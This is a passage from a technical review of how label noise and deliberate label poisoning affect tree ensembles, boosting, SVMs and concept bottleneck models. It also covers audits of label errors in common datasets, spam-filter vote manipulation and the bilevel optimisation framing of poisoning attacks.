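High accuracy with most training labels wrong would be impossible in a two-class problem, where the wrong answer becomes the more common one as soon as the flip rate passes one half. With more classes, random errors spread out. If a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other $K-1$ classes, the true class remains the most common label as long as

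$$1-\eta > \frac{\eta}{K-1}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \eta < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

This limit is 86% for seven classes and 90% for ten. If 60% of labels were flipped and spread evenly, a malware family would keep 40% of its own labels and each of the other six families would receive 10%. Bhargava and Stamp do not state how they chose replacement labels, but an even spread would fit the SVM's results. In the MNIST experiment, flipping 20% of labels leaves 80% of a digit's labels correct and gives each wrong digit about 2%, which is much milder than 20% noise in a two-class problem such as loan default.

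The malware families are also very unequal in size, and the three largest contain 97% of the samples. Random flips do the most damage to the labels of the small families. If 10% of all labels were flipped and spread evenly across the other families, about 48 of the 53 Harebot samples would keep their label, but about 130 samples of other malware would also be labelled Harebot. Overall accuracy could hide the effect of this damage, because a model could misclassify every sample from the four smallest families and still score about 97%.

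These facts explain why accuracy can stay high at high flip rates, but not why the forest beat the linear models on images and lost to the SVM on malware. The range of flip rates does not explain this difference either, since the forest's decline on the malware data began at low rates. Differences in settings are a more likely cause. Khan and Abusaqer's SVM was linear, but Bhargava and Stamp do not say whether theirs was. They also do not report the depth of their forest, its number of trees, or how many times they repeated the experiment.

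Other results in the malware study suggest that such details matter. A gradient boosting machine, which builds trees one after another, withstood the flips well, but XGBoost and LightGBM, two faster implementations of gradient boosting, declined much like the forest. By default, gradient boosting in scikit-learn grows trees up to three levels deep, while XGBoost allows six. If Bhargava and Stamp kept the defaults, the deeper trees had more room to fit wrong labels. Depth probably does not fully explain the forests' results, though, because scikit-learn grows forest trees to full depth by default and Khan and Abusaqer mention no limit on theirs. The studies do not establish how robust forests are in general, because they cover only one malware data set and two image data sets, and many settings are unknown.

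### Boosted trees fit the correct labels first

In *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*, Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024) tracked how XGBoost gradually adapts to wrong labels. They used four data sets with between 569 and 581,012 records, limited each tree to six levels, and flipped up to 60% of the training labels. They compared symmetric noise with pair noise, a class-dependent noise in which mislabeled records from a given class all receive the same wrong label. They ran each experiment only once.

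The researchers flipped 10% of the labels in Dry Bean, a data set of 13,611 beans in seven classes, and followed the model's predictions for the mislabeled beans. In the early rounds of boosting, the model mostly predicted their true classes. As it added trees to correct predictions that disagreed with the training labels, it increasingly predicted the wrong labels. It predicted the true class and the wrong label equally often after about 60 rounds under pair noise and 95 rounds under symmetric noise.

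At 30% noise, accuracy on the training labels kept rising while clean test accuracy fell, and it fell much faster under pair noise than under symmetric noise. With seven classes, 30% symmetric noise gives each wrong class 5% of the labels and leaves 70% with the true class, whereas pair noise gives the whole 30% to one wrong class. At 50% pair noise, the true class and that wrong class have equal shares of the labels, so no amount of data can separate them.

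Early stopping uses this delay by ending training once the loss stops improving. Eisenbürger and colleagues stopped training after ten rounds without sufficient improvement. At 30% noise, the stopped model had a clean test accuracy of 85.9% on the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high income, and 90.4% on the Breast Cancer data. Both tasks have two classes, so pair noise and symmetric noise are the same. Early stopping did not remove the problem. Attempts to remove or relabel suspect examples raised accuracy on some data sets and lowered it on others.

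A bank without clean labels can still choose when to stop training. If the label noise is symmetric, it can compare the model's accuracy after each round on a large enough set of held-out records with noisy labels.

*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, by Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), compares nine boosting methods on eight two-class data sets with 540 to 1,055 examples, averaging over 100 random splits into training and test data. AdaBoost's average error rose by 3.9 percentage points at 10% symmetric label noise and by 8.8 points at 20%. The error of their own method, RMBoost, rose by 1.7 and 4.1 points.

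RMBoost minimises the highest error rate it could have on any population in which each of its simple rules is about as accurate as on the training data. Mazuelas and Álvarez prove that this is equivalent to maximising the average margin, with a penalty on large weights, while keeping every score between −1/2 and 1/2. A few distant examples therefore cannot determine the model, as they can with the unhinged loss.

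A model can lose the least accuracy under label noise and still have a higher error than another model. Of the nine methods, XGBoost with a squared loss had the smallest average drop in accuracy at 20% noise, 2.8 points, but it was among the weaker methods on clean labels. On QSAR, a chemical dataset, its error rose from 23% without noise to 26% at 20% noise. AdaBoost's error rose far more, from 14% to 24%, but was still slightly lower than XGBoost's on the noisy data.

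### Single trees at similar noise rates

Experiments on single trees are rarer. Ghosh and colleagues and Mazuelas and Álvarez both used the German credit records, which allows a comparison between AdaBoost and a single tree with at least 50 training examples in every leaf. Without noise, AdaBoost was more accurate, at 76% to the single tree's 72%. At 20% noise, AdaBoost fell to 66%, while the single tree stayed at 72%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different splits and settings, but it suggests that a readable tree with large leaves can be more accurate than a vote of many trees when labels are noisy.

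*Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) compares greedy trees with trees whose splits are all optimised together. On synthetic data, all methods lost similar amounts of accuracy up to 20% label noise. Between 20% and 25% noise, two versions of the standard greedy algorithm lost 1.47 and 1.73 points. ConTree, which searches for the best tree with ordinary one-feature splits, lost 1.55 points, so this search did not help by itself. The hypersurface tree lost 0.91 points, but each of its splits can combine several features, which makes it harder to read.

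At noise levels of 5% and above, the hypersurface trees agreed with the noisy training labels more often than the true rule did, yet they still predicted new examples well. A model can therefore fit some wrong labels and still generalise well. With few splits, it can fit only a few of those errors, and each may affect only a small part of the population.

A tree can also limit the damage from wrong labels by stopping its splits early. *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels* (Wilton and Ye, 2023) identifies a class of "conservative" losses that lead to this early stopping and to noise-tolerant predictions. For example, if impurity is measured as the share of minority labels in a node, a split gains nothing when both children keep the parent's majority label. The tree then has little reason to divide a large group whose few minority labels are errors. The paper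 also proposes a loss with an adjustable parameter, so that users can make the tree more conservative when they expect more noise.

*Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) separates the effect of label changes on the values in a tree's leaves from their effect on its splits. A changed leaf value alters the prediction for one group, but a changed split near the top can reorganise the whole tree. Two trees trained on slightly different labels could therefore be equally accurate on test data but yield different reasons for rejecting the same loan applicant.

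### Wrong concept labels

A concept bottleneck model needs many more labels per example, so there is more room for error. CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs, has 200 species and 112 yes-or-no concepts such as "grey back". If 10% of the concept labels are wrong, the average photograph has about 11 wrong labels even if its species is right. Training can add more errors, as Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*. The usual procedure crops photographs at random to add variety, and a crop can cut off the beak whose colour a label describes.

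These errors can harm the model in two places. The network $g$ that recognises concepts learns from the wrong labels and becomes less accurate. The model $f$ that turns concepts into a final answer may also learn from them and give the concepts the wrong weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) explains that a linear $f$ can amplify an error in a concept with a large weight. Its alternative compares the predicted concepts with a typical list for each class and picks the closest class. This method was less sensitive than a weighted sum when up to 50% of the concept scores were moved to the wrong side of 0.5 at test time. The experiment left the training labels unchanged, so it tests only how wrong concepts affect the final answer.

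Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the effect of wrong training labels by flipping each concept label with a fixed probability and, with the same probability, replacing each class label with a different one chosen at random. They used CUB, which has 5,994 training photographs, and AwA2, which has 50 kinds of animal and 85 concepts. Results were averaged over three random seeds. In their main experiments, they trained $g$ and $f$ independently, with a linear $f$.

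On clean labels, the CUB model recognised 96.5% of concepts correctly and identified 74.3% of birds. With 20% noise, these figures fell to 91.6% and 50.3%, and with 40% noise to 85.4% and 4.0%. At 40% noise, the model got about 16 of the 112 concepts wrong per bird, up from about 4 on clean labels. Related species may differ in only a few concepts, so 16 errors can easily make one bird look like another. AwA2 has fewer and more distinct classes. Its task accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 82.3% at 20% noise, but dropped to 41.9% at 40%.

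Park and colleagues found that concept errors alone did almost as much harm as concept and class errors together. They attribute this partly to the simple linear $f$, which has little capacity to fit wrong class labels. But the same flip rate also removes more information from concept labels than from class labels. A concept has only two possible values, so 40% noise is close to the 50% at which its labels carry no information. When 40% of species labels change at random, 60% of each species' labels remain correct, and each of the other 199 species accounts for about 0.2%.

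Random label flips do the most damage to rare concepts. If a concept is present in 5% of photographs, 20% symmetric noise leaves it labelled as present in 23%, and only about one in six of those labels is correct. At 40% noise, it is labelled as present in 41%, and about one in 14 of those labels is correct. Park and colleagues found that the damage was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. At 40% noise, accuracy fell to 39.6% on this group but was still 98.6% on the other concepts. Similar concepts failed with different random seeds, so the pattern was not due to which labels happened to be flipped.

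For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all in the vulnerable group. At high noise rates, the weights also became misleading about how the model recognises a species. For Le Conte's sparrow, the order of the most influential concepts was largely the same at 20% noise, but at 40% the informative concepts lost weight and irrelevant ones gained it.

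### Accurate answers from meaningless concepts

The training method determines whether noise mainly damages the final answers or the concepts. In sequential training, $f$ learns from the concepts that $g$ predicts. In joint training, the two learn together, and the model balances the accuracy of the concepts against that of the answers. Park and colleagues obtained these accuracies on CUB, in per cent:

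| Training | Accuracy of | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Species | 57.7 | 50.3 | 23.3 | 4.0 |
| Independent | Concepts | 93.8 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 85.4 |
| Sequential | Species | 66.6 | 59.3 | 47.0 | 6.1 |
| Sequential | Concepts | 93.8 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 85.4 |
| Joint | Species | 75.2 | 69.2 | 59.8 | 50.1 |
| Joint | Concepts | 85.9 | 78.4 | 67.6 | 57.3 |

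At 40% noise, the jointly trained model identified half the birds while getting 43% of the concepts wrong. For a concept present in 5% of photographs, always answering "absent" would be wrong only 5% of the time. The model probably identified those birds correctly because its concept values leaked information about the species. A bank that checked only clean test accuracy would prefer joint training, even though the jointly trained model's explanations would be the least trustworthy of the three.

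Errors that are consistent within a class can produce a similar result. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to label the CUB concepts for each species. Its labels agreed with the human ones 21.8% of the time, but a model trained on them still identified 68.5% of the birds, less than six percentage points below the model trained on human labels. If every photograph of one species has the same wrong concept label, that label still helps to distinguish the species, so the model can identify the bird correctly even when the concept is wrong.

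### Why human correction becomes less useful

An expert can correct a concept bottleneck model while using it. If the model has missed a bone spur in an X-ray, a doctor can change that concept to "present", and $f$ then calculates a new answer. Correcting concepts cannot repair an $f$ that has learned the wrong weights. When Park and colleagues corrected every concept, the clean CUB model identified 99.8% of birds. Accuracy was 98.4% for the model trained with 10% noise, 95.7% with 20%, 89.4% with 30% and 53.1% with 40%. At 40% noise, the model with every concept corrected was less accurate than the clean model with no corrections.

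People also make mistakes when they correct concepts. Park and colleagues found that a few wrong corrections did little harm to a model trained on clean labels, but much more to one trained on noisy labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a test in which each human answer was wrong with a probability of 10% or 20%. The usual approach treats every answer as correct. The paper's noise-aware version, which allows for wrong answers, performed best in all four settings. On CUB with 20% wrong answers, it scored 93.7 on the paper's AUC measure of performance under correction, and no other model exceeded 84.0. These results show that the method helps with errors during use, but not that it would withstand wrong concept labels in training.

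### Remedies for noisy concepts

Park and colleagues propose training with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and changing how experts correct the model. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the model's current weights, while SAM lowers the highest loss it can find within a small distance of them. SAM therefore favours solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly.

On CUB, SAM raised species accuracy by 4.7 points on clean labels, 3.9 points at 20% noise and 1.0 point at 40%. This looks more like a general improvement in training than protection against noise. The results on AwA2 are more encouraging, because the gain grew from 1.3 points on clean labels to 4.7 points at 40% noise. At 30% noise on CUB, symmetric cross-entropy, an existing loss for noisy labels, slightly outperformed SAM, with 27.0% species accuracy against 26.6%.

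Changing how concepts were chosen for human correction had a larger effect. An expert rarely has time to check all 112 concepts, so Park and colleagues ranked them by how uncertain the model was about each. At 20% noise, correcting ten randomly chosen concepts raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%. Correcting the ten most uncertain concepts raised it to 82.0%, and adding SAM brought it to 85.1%. At 40% noise, the combination reached only 12.4%. The method assumes that the expert's corrections are right and that the model's uncertainty predicts its errors well.

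Penaloza and colleagues changed the loss instead. Ordinary concept training uses cross-entropy, which moves the model towards every label it receives. If the model gives a label probability $\pi$, the size of the push is $1-\pi$. Their method, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), first draws a guess from the model's own probabilities. If the guess matches the label, the model does not change. If it differs, the model moves towards the label as usual. A mismatch has probability $1-\pi$, so the average push becomes

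$$(1-\pi)\times(1-\pi) = (1-\pi)^2$$

This is never larger than $1-\pi$. Penaloza and colleagues use this to prove that noisy labels shift CPO's average update less than cross-entropy's. The proof is weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem, because a lower learning rate would also shrink every update without making the model more robust.

The CPO formula changes how confident the model becomes. Suppose a concept is present in a group of similar images, but 20% of their labels are wrong. Under cross-entropy, the pushes from right and wrong labels balance when the model gives "present" a probability of 80%. Under CPO, they balance when $0.8(1-p)^2 = 0.2p^2$, so the probability $p$ is about 67%. Both models predict that the concept is present, but the CPO model is less sure. This lower confidence may help an expert find doubtful concepts, and CPO models responded better to corrections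 than ordinary ones in most of the experiments.

Penaloza and colleagues flipped 10% to 40% of the concept labels on CUB, AwA2 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and kept all the class labels correct. They trained $g$ and $f$ jointly. CPO generally reduced the loss of accuracy, although its response to human corrections also deteriorated severely at 40% noise. They then tested a more realistic pattern of noise on CUB, whose annotators had rated their confidence in each label from 1 to 4. The flip rate ranged from 10% for the most confident labels to 40% for the least confident.

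Under this pattern, species accuracy was 73.3% with cross-entropy and 79.3% with CPO. Most of that six-point difference was already present without added noise, when accuracy was 75.3% and 80.0%. CPO's benefit is clearer for the concepts. The noise lowered their average AUC (the chance that the model scores a random image with the concept above one without it) from 93.7% to 87.6% with cross-entropy and from 95.2% to 91.3% with CPO.

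Sometimes a model does not need to learn $f$. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses images of puzzle boards that are valid only if every constraint holds, so designers know the rule from concepts to answer in advance and can write it into the model. The experiment flipped up to 30% of the training labels and compared this fixed rule with a learned one and with an ordinary neural network. The model with the fixed rule was the most accurate. A lender could do the same if its policy already specified how to combine the concepts, but most prediction problems have no such rule.

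### The same number of flips, chosen for damage

Khan and Abusaqer found that the forest, which had withstood random flips best, was easy to manipulate with a backdoor. They added a small white square to 5% of the training images and labelled those images as class 0. Accuracy on clean test images changed by at most a tenth of a point on both collections, but the forest assigned at least 99% of test images from other classes to class 0 when they contained the square.

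Mazuelas and Álvarez compared flipping labels at random with flipping chosen labels at the same rates. To choose the labels, they trained a LogitBoost model on clean data and flipped the labels of the examples that it classified correctly with the largest margins. The table shows the average increase in test error, in percentage points, on their eight small data sets.

| Method | 10% random | 10% chosen | 20% random | 20% chosen |
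|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 3.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 16.4 |
| LogitBoost | 3.3 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| XGBoost with squared loss | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 9.4 |
| RMBoost | 1.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 10.8 |

Compared with random flips, flips chosen by margin roughly doubled the damage to AdaBoost and more than tripled it for XGBoost with a squared loss at the 20% rate. Flips chosen by margin can fall on many similar examples and reverse the majority label among them.

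Even with more training data, chosen flips did much more harm than random ones. Mazuelas and Álvarez also trained on 5,000 examples from each of three larger data sets, two from particle physics and one on forest cover. On each, RMBoost's error rose by only one point when 20% of labels were flipped at random, but by 13 to 15 points when the flips were chosen. AdaBoost's error rose by two to four points with random flips and by 16 to 19 with chosen ones, reaching 50% on one of the physics data sets, the same as random guessing.

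Even these chosen flips do not measure the worst case. The selection depends on one LogitBoost model trained on clean data and ignores how the victim's model will change once the labels are wrong. On the QSAR data, flipping 20% of the labels this way raised LogitBoost's own error to 22%, while random flips raised it to 24%.

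## Label errors and poisoning observed in real data

Audits of popular datasets have found wrong labels on between 0.15% and about 12% of examples. These errors are not aimed at a model, but they are more common in some classes and on examples that are hard to classify. They can do more harm in training than the same number of random label flips, and they distort test scores in ways that a simple formula cannot correct. There is much less evidence of deliberate poisoning. The best-documented cases concern spam filters, and none involves an interpretable model.

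### Audits of widely used datasets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten image, text and audio datasets for wrong labels. They used a model to flag examples whose labels looked improbable, then paid five workers to judge each flagged example (only a sample of them in the two largest datasets). On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong, so the average error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%.

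These rates are underestimates, because the workers reviewed only the examples that the model had flagged. When experts reviewed a sample from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they rejected 16% of the labels that the model had not flagged. Northcutt and colleagues therefore raised their estimate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%. But more than half of that 16% were incomplete rather than false, because the photograph showed both the labelled object and another one. Without such photographs, the error rate from the same review is about 9%.

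For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including 3.8% on images that show nothing from the 1,000 classes.

Document collections have similar error rates. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which had been sorted into 16 categories. They judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong, with rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The original release never defined its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write their own definitions, and a different boundary between categories such as letters and memos would change the count. In *Label Errors in the Tobacco3482 Dataset*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) studied a smaller collection from the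 same archive and found that 11.7% of labels were wrong and another 16.7% of pages had more than one valid label.

| Dataset | Content | Wrong labels | Who checked what |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% | Northcutt and colleagues, flagged examples only |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% | Same |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.9% | Same |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% | Same |
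| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.1% | Same, estimated from a sample |
| RVL-CDIP | Scanned pages | 10.5% | Larson and Leach, every page |
| Tobacco3482 | Scanned pages | 11.7% | Lim and colleagues, every page |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 12% | Volkov and colleagues, every validation image |

### Human mistakes depend on the example

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 to compare human errors with artificial ones (*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*). Three workers labelled each image, and about 18% of the labels were wrong. At least one label was wrong for 40% of the images. The share would have been about 44% if the workers had erred independently and at the same rate on every image, so the errors were somewhat concentrated on the same images.

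Some of this concentration comes from the classes, since workers often confused trucks with cars, but the errors also varied within each class. Wei and colleagues divided each class into five groups of similar-looking images and compared the mistakes in each group with artificial noise that depended only on the class. The human errors differed far more between groups than expected by chance ($p \approx 10^{-36}$). The noise was therefore feature-dependent, contrary to the symmetric model.

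They then trained the same neural network on human labels and on artificial labels with the same rates of confusion between classes. When trained on correct labels, the network reached 92.9% accuracy on clean test data. The table gives its test accuracy after training on the noisy labels.

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Human errors | Artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
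| One worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

Wei and colleagues found that when 17% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, human errors lowered a network's accuracy by about eight points and artificial errors by about two. People tend to give similar images the same wrong label, so the network can learn the mistake as if it were a real pattern. The gap between human and artificial errors was only 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, and some training methods designed for noisy labels nearly removed it on CIFAR-10. The study did not test a decision tree or any other interpretable model.

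The CIFAR-100 labels show how such errors could make a decision tree fail. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the workers' most common label was wrong. Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee for pure leaves requires every example's noise rate to be below one half, so it does not cover these classes. A leaf containing only these pine trees would predict the wrong class, and more data labelled the same way would not help.

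ImageNet's wrong labels also tend to be on photographs hard to classify. Volkov and colleagues relabelled photographs and used the new labels to score models on those with one labelled class. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that relies less on ImageNet's training labels than specialised classifiers do, correctly classified 81% of the photographs whose old label was correct and 46% of those whose old label was wrong.

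*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports a larger contrast. Of the 1,892 ImageNet photographs that 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels all got wrong, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all photographs. But a classifier that correctly names the object in a mislabelled photograph counts as wrong, so mislabelled photographs would be overrepresented among the failures even if label errors were random. The contrast therefore does not by itself show that label errors cluster on hard images.

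The 61% amounts to about 1,100 photographs, only a fifth of those with wrong labels. For each of the others, at least one of the 66 classifiers predicted the same wrong label that the photograph carried. Under symmetric noise, which assigns wrong labels at random, a photograph of a snake might be labelled "teapot", and hardly any classifier would predict that. Most of ImageNet's errors must therefore be plausible mistakes that a model can learn.

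### Hospital, court and credit records

Interpretable models are used more often on tabular records than on photographs, but label audits are rarer for tabular records. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* (Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues, 2025) checked 37,651 pregnancy records at a Dublin hospital against a list of gestational diabetes cases that the hospital's diabetes team compiled from laboratory results. The records omitted 14.3% of the true cases and wrongly reported the disease in 2.3% of the other pregnancies, so the noise was class-dependent. About 3.5% of all labels were wrong.

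Germaine and colleagues trained several models to predict the disease from data available by the twelfth week of pregnancy. These included a logistic regression with 79 input features and an explainable boosting machine, which mainly adds up one readable curve per feature. They measured average precision, which is high when the patients with the highest predicted risks are the ones who develop the disease. Label errors in the training data made almost no difference. Logistic regression scored 0.451 when trained on the raw labels and 0.450 when trained on validated ones, and the boosting machine scored 0.456 and 0.450. Errors in the test labels mattered much more, lowering the score of the logistic regression trained on validated labels from 0.450 to 0.395.

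The validated data excluded every patient on whom the two sources disagreed, although the researchers could have corrected those labels instead. If these patients were the hardest to predict, the clean test was easier than real use, and part of the drop from 0.450 to 0.395 comes from adding them back.

Other medical labels may be much less accurate. *Predictive modeling of structured electronic health records for adverse drug event detection* cites a Swedish review in which around 20% of primary diagnosis codes were wrong, and adds that strategic billing can influence the choice of code. A hospital that picks a code to increase its payment corrupts the label deliberately but without aiming to harm a model, so the case does not fit well as either noise or poisoning.

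Data can also bias a model when every label is correct. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compiled data from Broward County, Florida, to test COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the file on reoffending within two years excluded recent defendants who had not reoffended but kept 998 who had. The file therefore shows a reoffending rate of 45.1% instead of the correct 36.2%.

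This mistake gives the file about 1.44 times as many reoffenders as it should have. If the extra ones are spread evenly, a group with a true reoffending rate of 42% appears to have one of 51%, and a tree leaf or rule for that group will wrongly predict reoffending. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) built readable rule lists on Broward County data that were about as accurate as COMPAS. Any rule list trained on the two-year file would have inherited its error.

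The German credit records, which Ghosh and colleagues and Mazuelas and Álvarez used in their noise experiments, have a different kind of error. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the documentation of the widely used version's value codes contains severe errors. A tree can still split correctly on a wrongly described code, so its accuracy need not suffer, but a person who reads the tree will misunderstand why it refuses a loan.

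### How wrong test labels distort a score

Suppose a two-class model is right in 90% of cases and chance flips 5% of the test labels, independently of the model's mistakes. The calculation for symmetric noise in training records applies here too, and gives a measured accuracy of

$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

If the flip rate $e$ is known, the true accuracy $a$ follows from the measured accuracy $m$:

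$$a = \frac{m-e}{1-2e}$$

The correction fails when label errors and model errors fall on the same examples. The 90% model has a measured accuracy of 85% if all the wrong labels are on cases it gets right, and 95% if they are all on cases it gets wrong, because its predictions then match every wrong label. The formula would convert that 95% to a true accuracy of 100%.

RVL-CDIP appears close to this second extreme. If its test set has the same error rate as the whole collection, a perfect classifier would score about 89.5%. Yet the best published score is 98.8%, which a model can reach only by reproducing almost nine in ten of the wrong labels. Larson and Leach found that 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set, so models may have memorised some of the wrong labels. The rest must follow patterns that models can learn. When they corrected both the labels and the dataset's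 other defects, the 13 models they retrained scored between 0.9 and 2.9 points higher.

Wrong test labels can also change how models rank against each other. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 classifiers on the ImageNet photographs whose labels they had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. Across the full test set, the corrections left the ranking largely unchanged. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if these mislabelled photographs made up about 9% of the test set instead of about 3%.

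These results suggest that simpler models, which could include interpretable ones, may be the better choice where labels are noisy, but the evidence is weak. ResNet-18 has millions of weights and is not interpretable. The selection of photographs may also have favoured it, because the researchers used ResNet-50 to flag the errors and propose the new labels, and ResNet-18 is closely related and so likely to agree with those labels.

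### False reports to spam filters

Attackers have tampered with labels on a large scale in at least one field. Webmail providers let users mark messages as "spam" or "not spam" and rely on these votes to identify spam. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large provider and found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages. The votes gave spam the wrong label, so the senders' addresses stayed in use longer. The researchers' detection method identified 1.1 million accounts that may have taken part.

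Spammers have also tried to shift Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These spammers had more power than strict label flippers because they could write the messages as well as label them. Bursztein does not report the effect on the filter's accuracy.

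Other well-known examples are experiments. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Graham-Cumming reviewed published attacks on spam filters that learn a probability for each word, then tested a new one. The new attack needed 341,700 junk messages, each containing one invented word, to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages past the filter. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to defeat. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that a better-designed attack could make one such filter, SpamBayes, useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. Their result doesn't show that a spammer has carried out the attack.

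### Why missing reports prove little

Surveys of practitioners reveal more about how much companies fear poisoning than about how often it happens. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) confirmed an earlier finding that companies fear poisoning more than any other threat to their AI systems. It also confirmed that people already circumvent machine-learning systems in industry, but circumvention includes disguising an input to fool a trained model, which does not change the training data.

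*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) asked 271 practitioners about their data and who can access it. It concluded that poisoning research assumes attackers can alter an unrealistically large share of the training data, which is a reason for caution about experiments that let an attacker choose 20% of the labels. The study also mentions reports of real poisoning, but notes that the fraction of companies that allow access to their training data is unknown.

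Public incident records omit attacks that nobody notices. The AI Incident Database, for example, contains only what journalists, users and researchers submit, as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains. Poisoning is easy to miss. The detection methods in use before Ramachandran and colleagues' work could not identify the false votes, even though more than a million accounts may have been casting them.

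Ordinary errors can also hide deliberate ones. The Dublin hospital's records contained 1,335 wrong diabetes labels. Deliberately changing another 100 would have raised the overall error rate only from about 3.5% to 3.8%. Even a full audit would show only that the labels were wrong, because a false entry looks the same whether a midwife made it by mistake or an attacker made it on purpose.

None of these documented poisoning cases involves an interpretable model. The closest is Gmail, whose defences include a linear classifier, but Bursztein describes that classifier as large, and it works alongside a neural network, a reputation system and other methods. Spam filters may dominate the record because anyone with an email account can submit labels to them and their operators watch for abuse. A bank's loan outcomes or a court's arrest records are harder for outsiders to change, but an insider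 who changed them would be less likely to face such monitoring.

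## Choosing the corrupted data as a bilevel optimisation problem

The spammers who attacked webmail filters relied on volume, but an attacker who can change only a few records has to choose them well, which means solving a bilevel optimisation problem. For linear models, researchers can usually compute a harmful corruption within seconds, but proving that no other corruption does more harm is much harder.

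### A training run inside the attacker's problem

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, give a formula that covers the earlier attacks on two-class models. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\max_{D' \in \Phi}\; L(D_{\text{val}}, \hat w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat w \in \arg\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}(D', w)$$

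The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training, which finds the weights $\hat w$ that minimise the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the corrupted data $D'$. In the outer problem, the attacker searches the set $\Phi$ of permitted corruptions for the one whose trained model has the highest loss $L$ on $D_{\text{val}}$, a set of clean validation examples. The attacker's budget determines what $\Phi$ contains. If an employee at the bank can change three labels, $\Phi$ contains every version of the loan records that differs from the original in at most three labels.

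The outer loss is usually a smooth substitute for the number of errors, because most small changes to the data leave the error count unchanged and so give the attacker no direction in which to search. But a higher loss does not always mean more errors. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) found that quadrupling the budget on a spam data set raised the attacker's loss from about 908 to 998 but hardly changed test accuracy.

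Other goals need only a different outer loss. To make a model classify 8s as 3s, Muñoz-González and colleagues labelled the validation 8s as 3s and minimised the loss on those labels. An attacker can also target the weights that people use to interpret a model. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, altered the features of 1,600 wines so that a linear SVM would give alcohol far more weight than any of the other ten measurements. Anyone relying on those weights would wrongly conclude that alcohol largely determines a wine's quality.

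The corrupted examples affect the validation loss only through $\hat w$, so the attacker cannot solve the outer problem before considering training. The attacker also cannot just pick the most damaging weights, because there may be no permitted data set that produces them. As Cinà and colleagues point out, the two problems also have opposite aims, since the inner one minimises a loss and the outer one maximises a loss on data from the same source.

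Economists call this structure a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds optimally. In *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) describe the attacker as the leader and the model as the follower. The analogy is imperfect, because a follower in economics sees the leader's move, whereas the bank trains its model without knowing there is an attacker. The bank's ignorance helps the attacker, who can predict the bank's response by running the same training algorithm.

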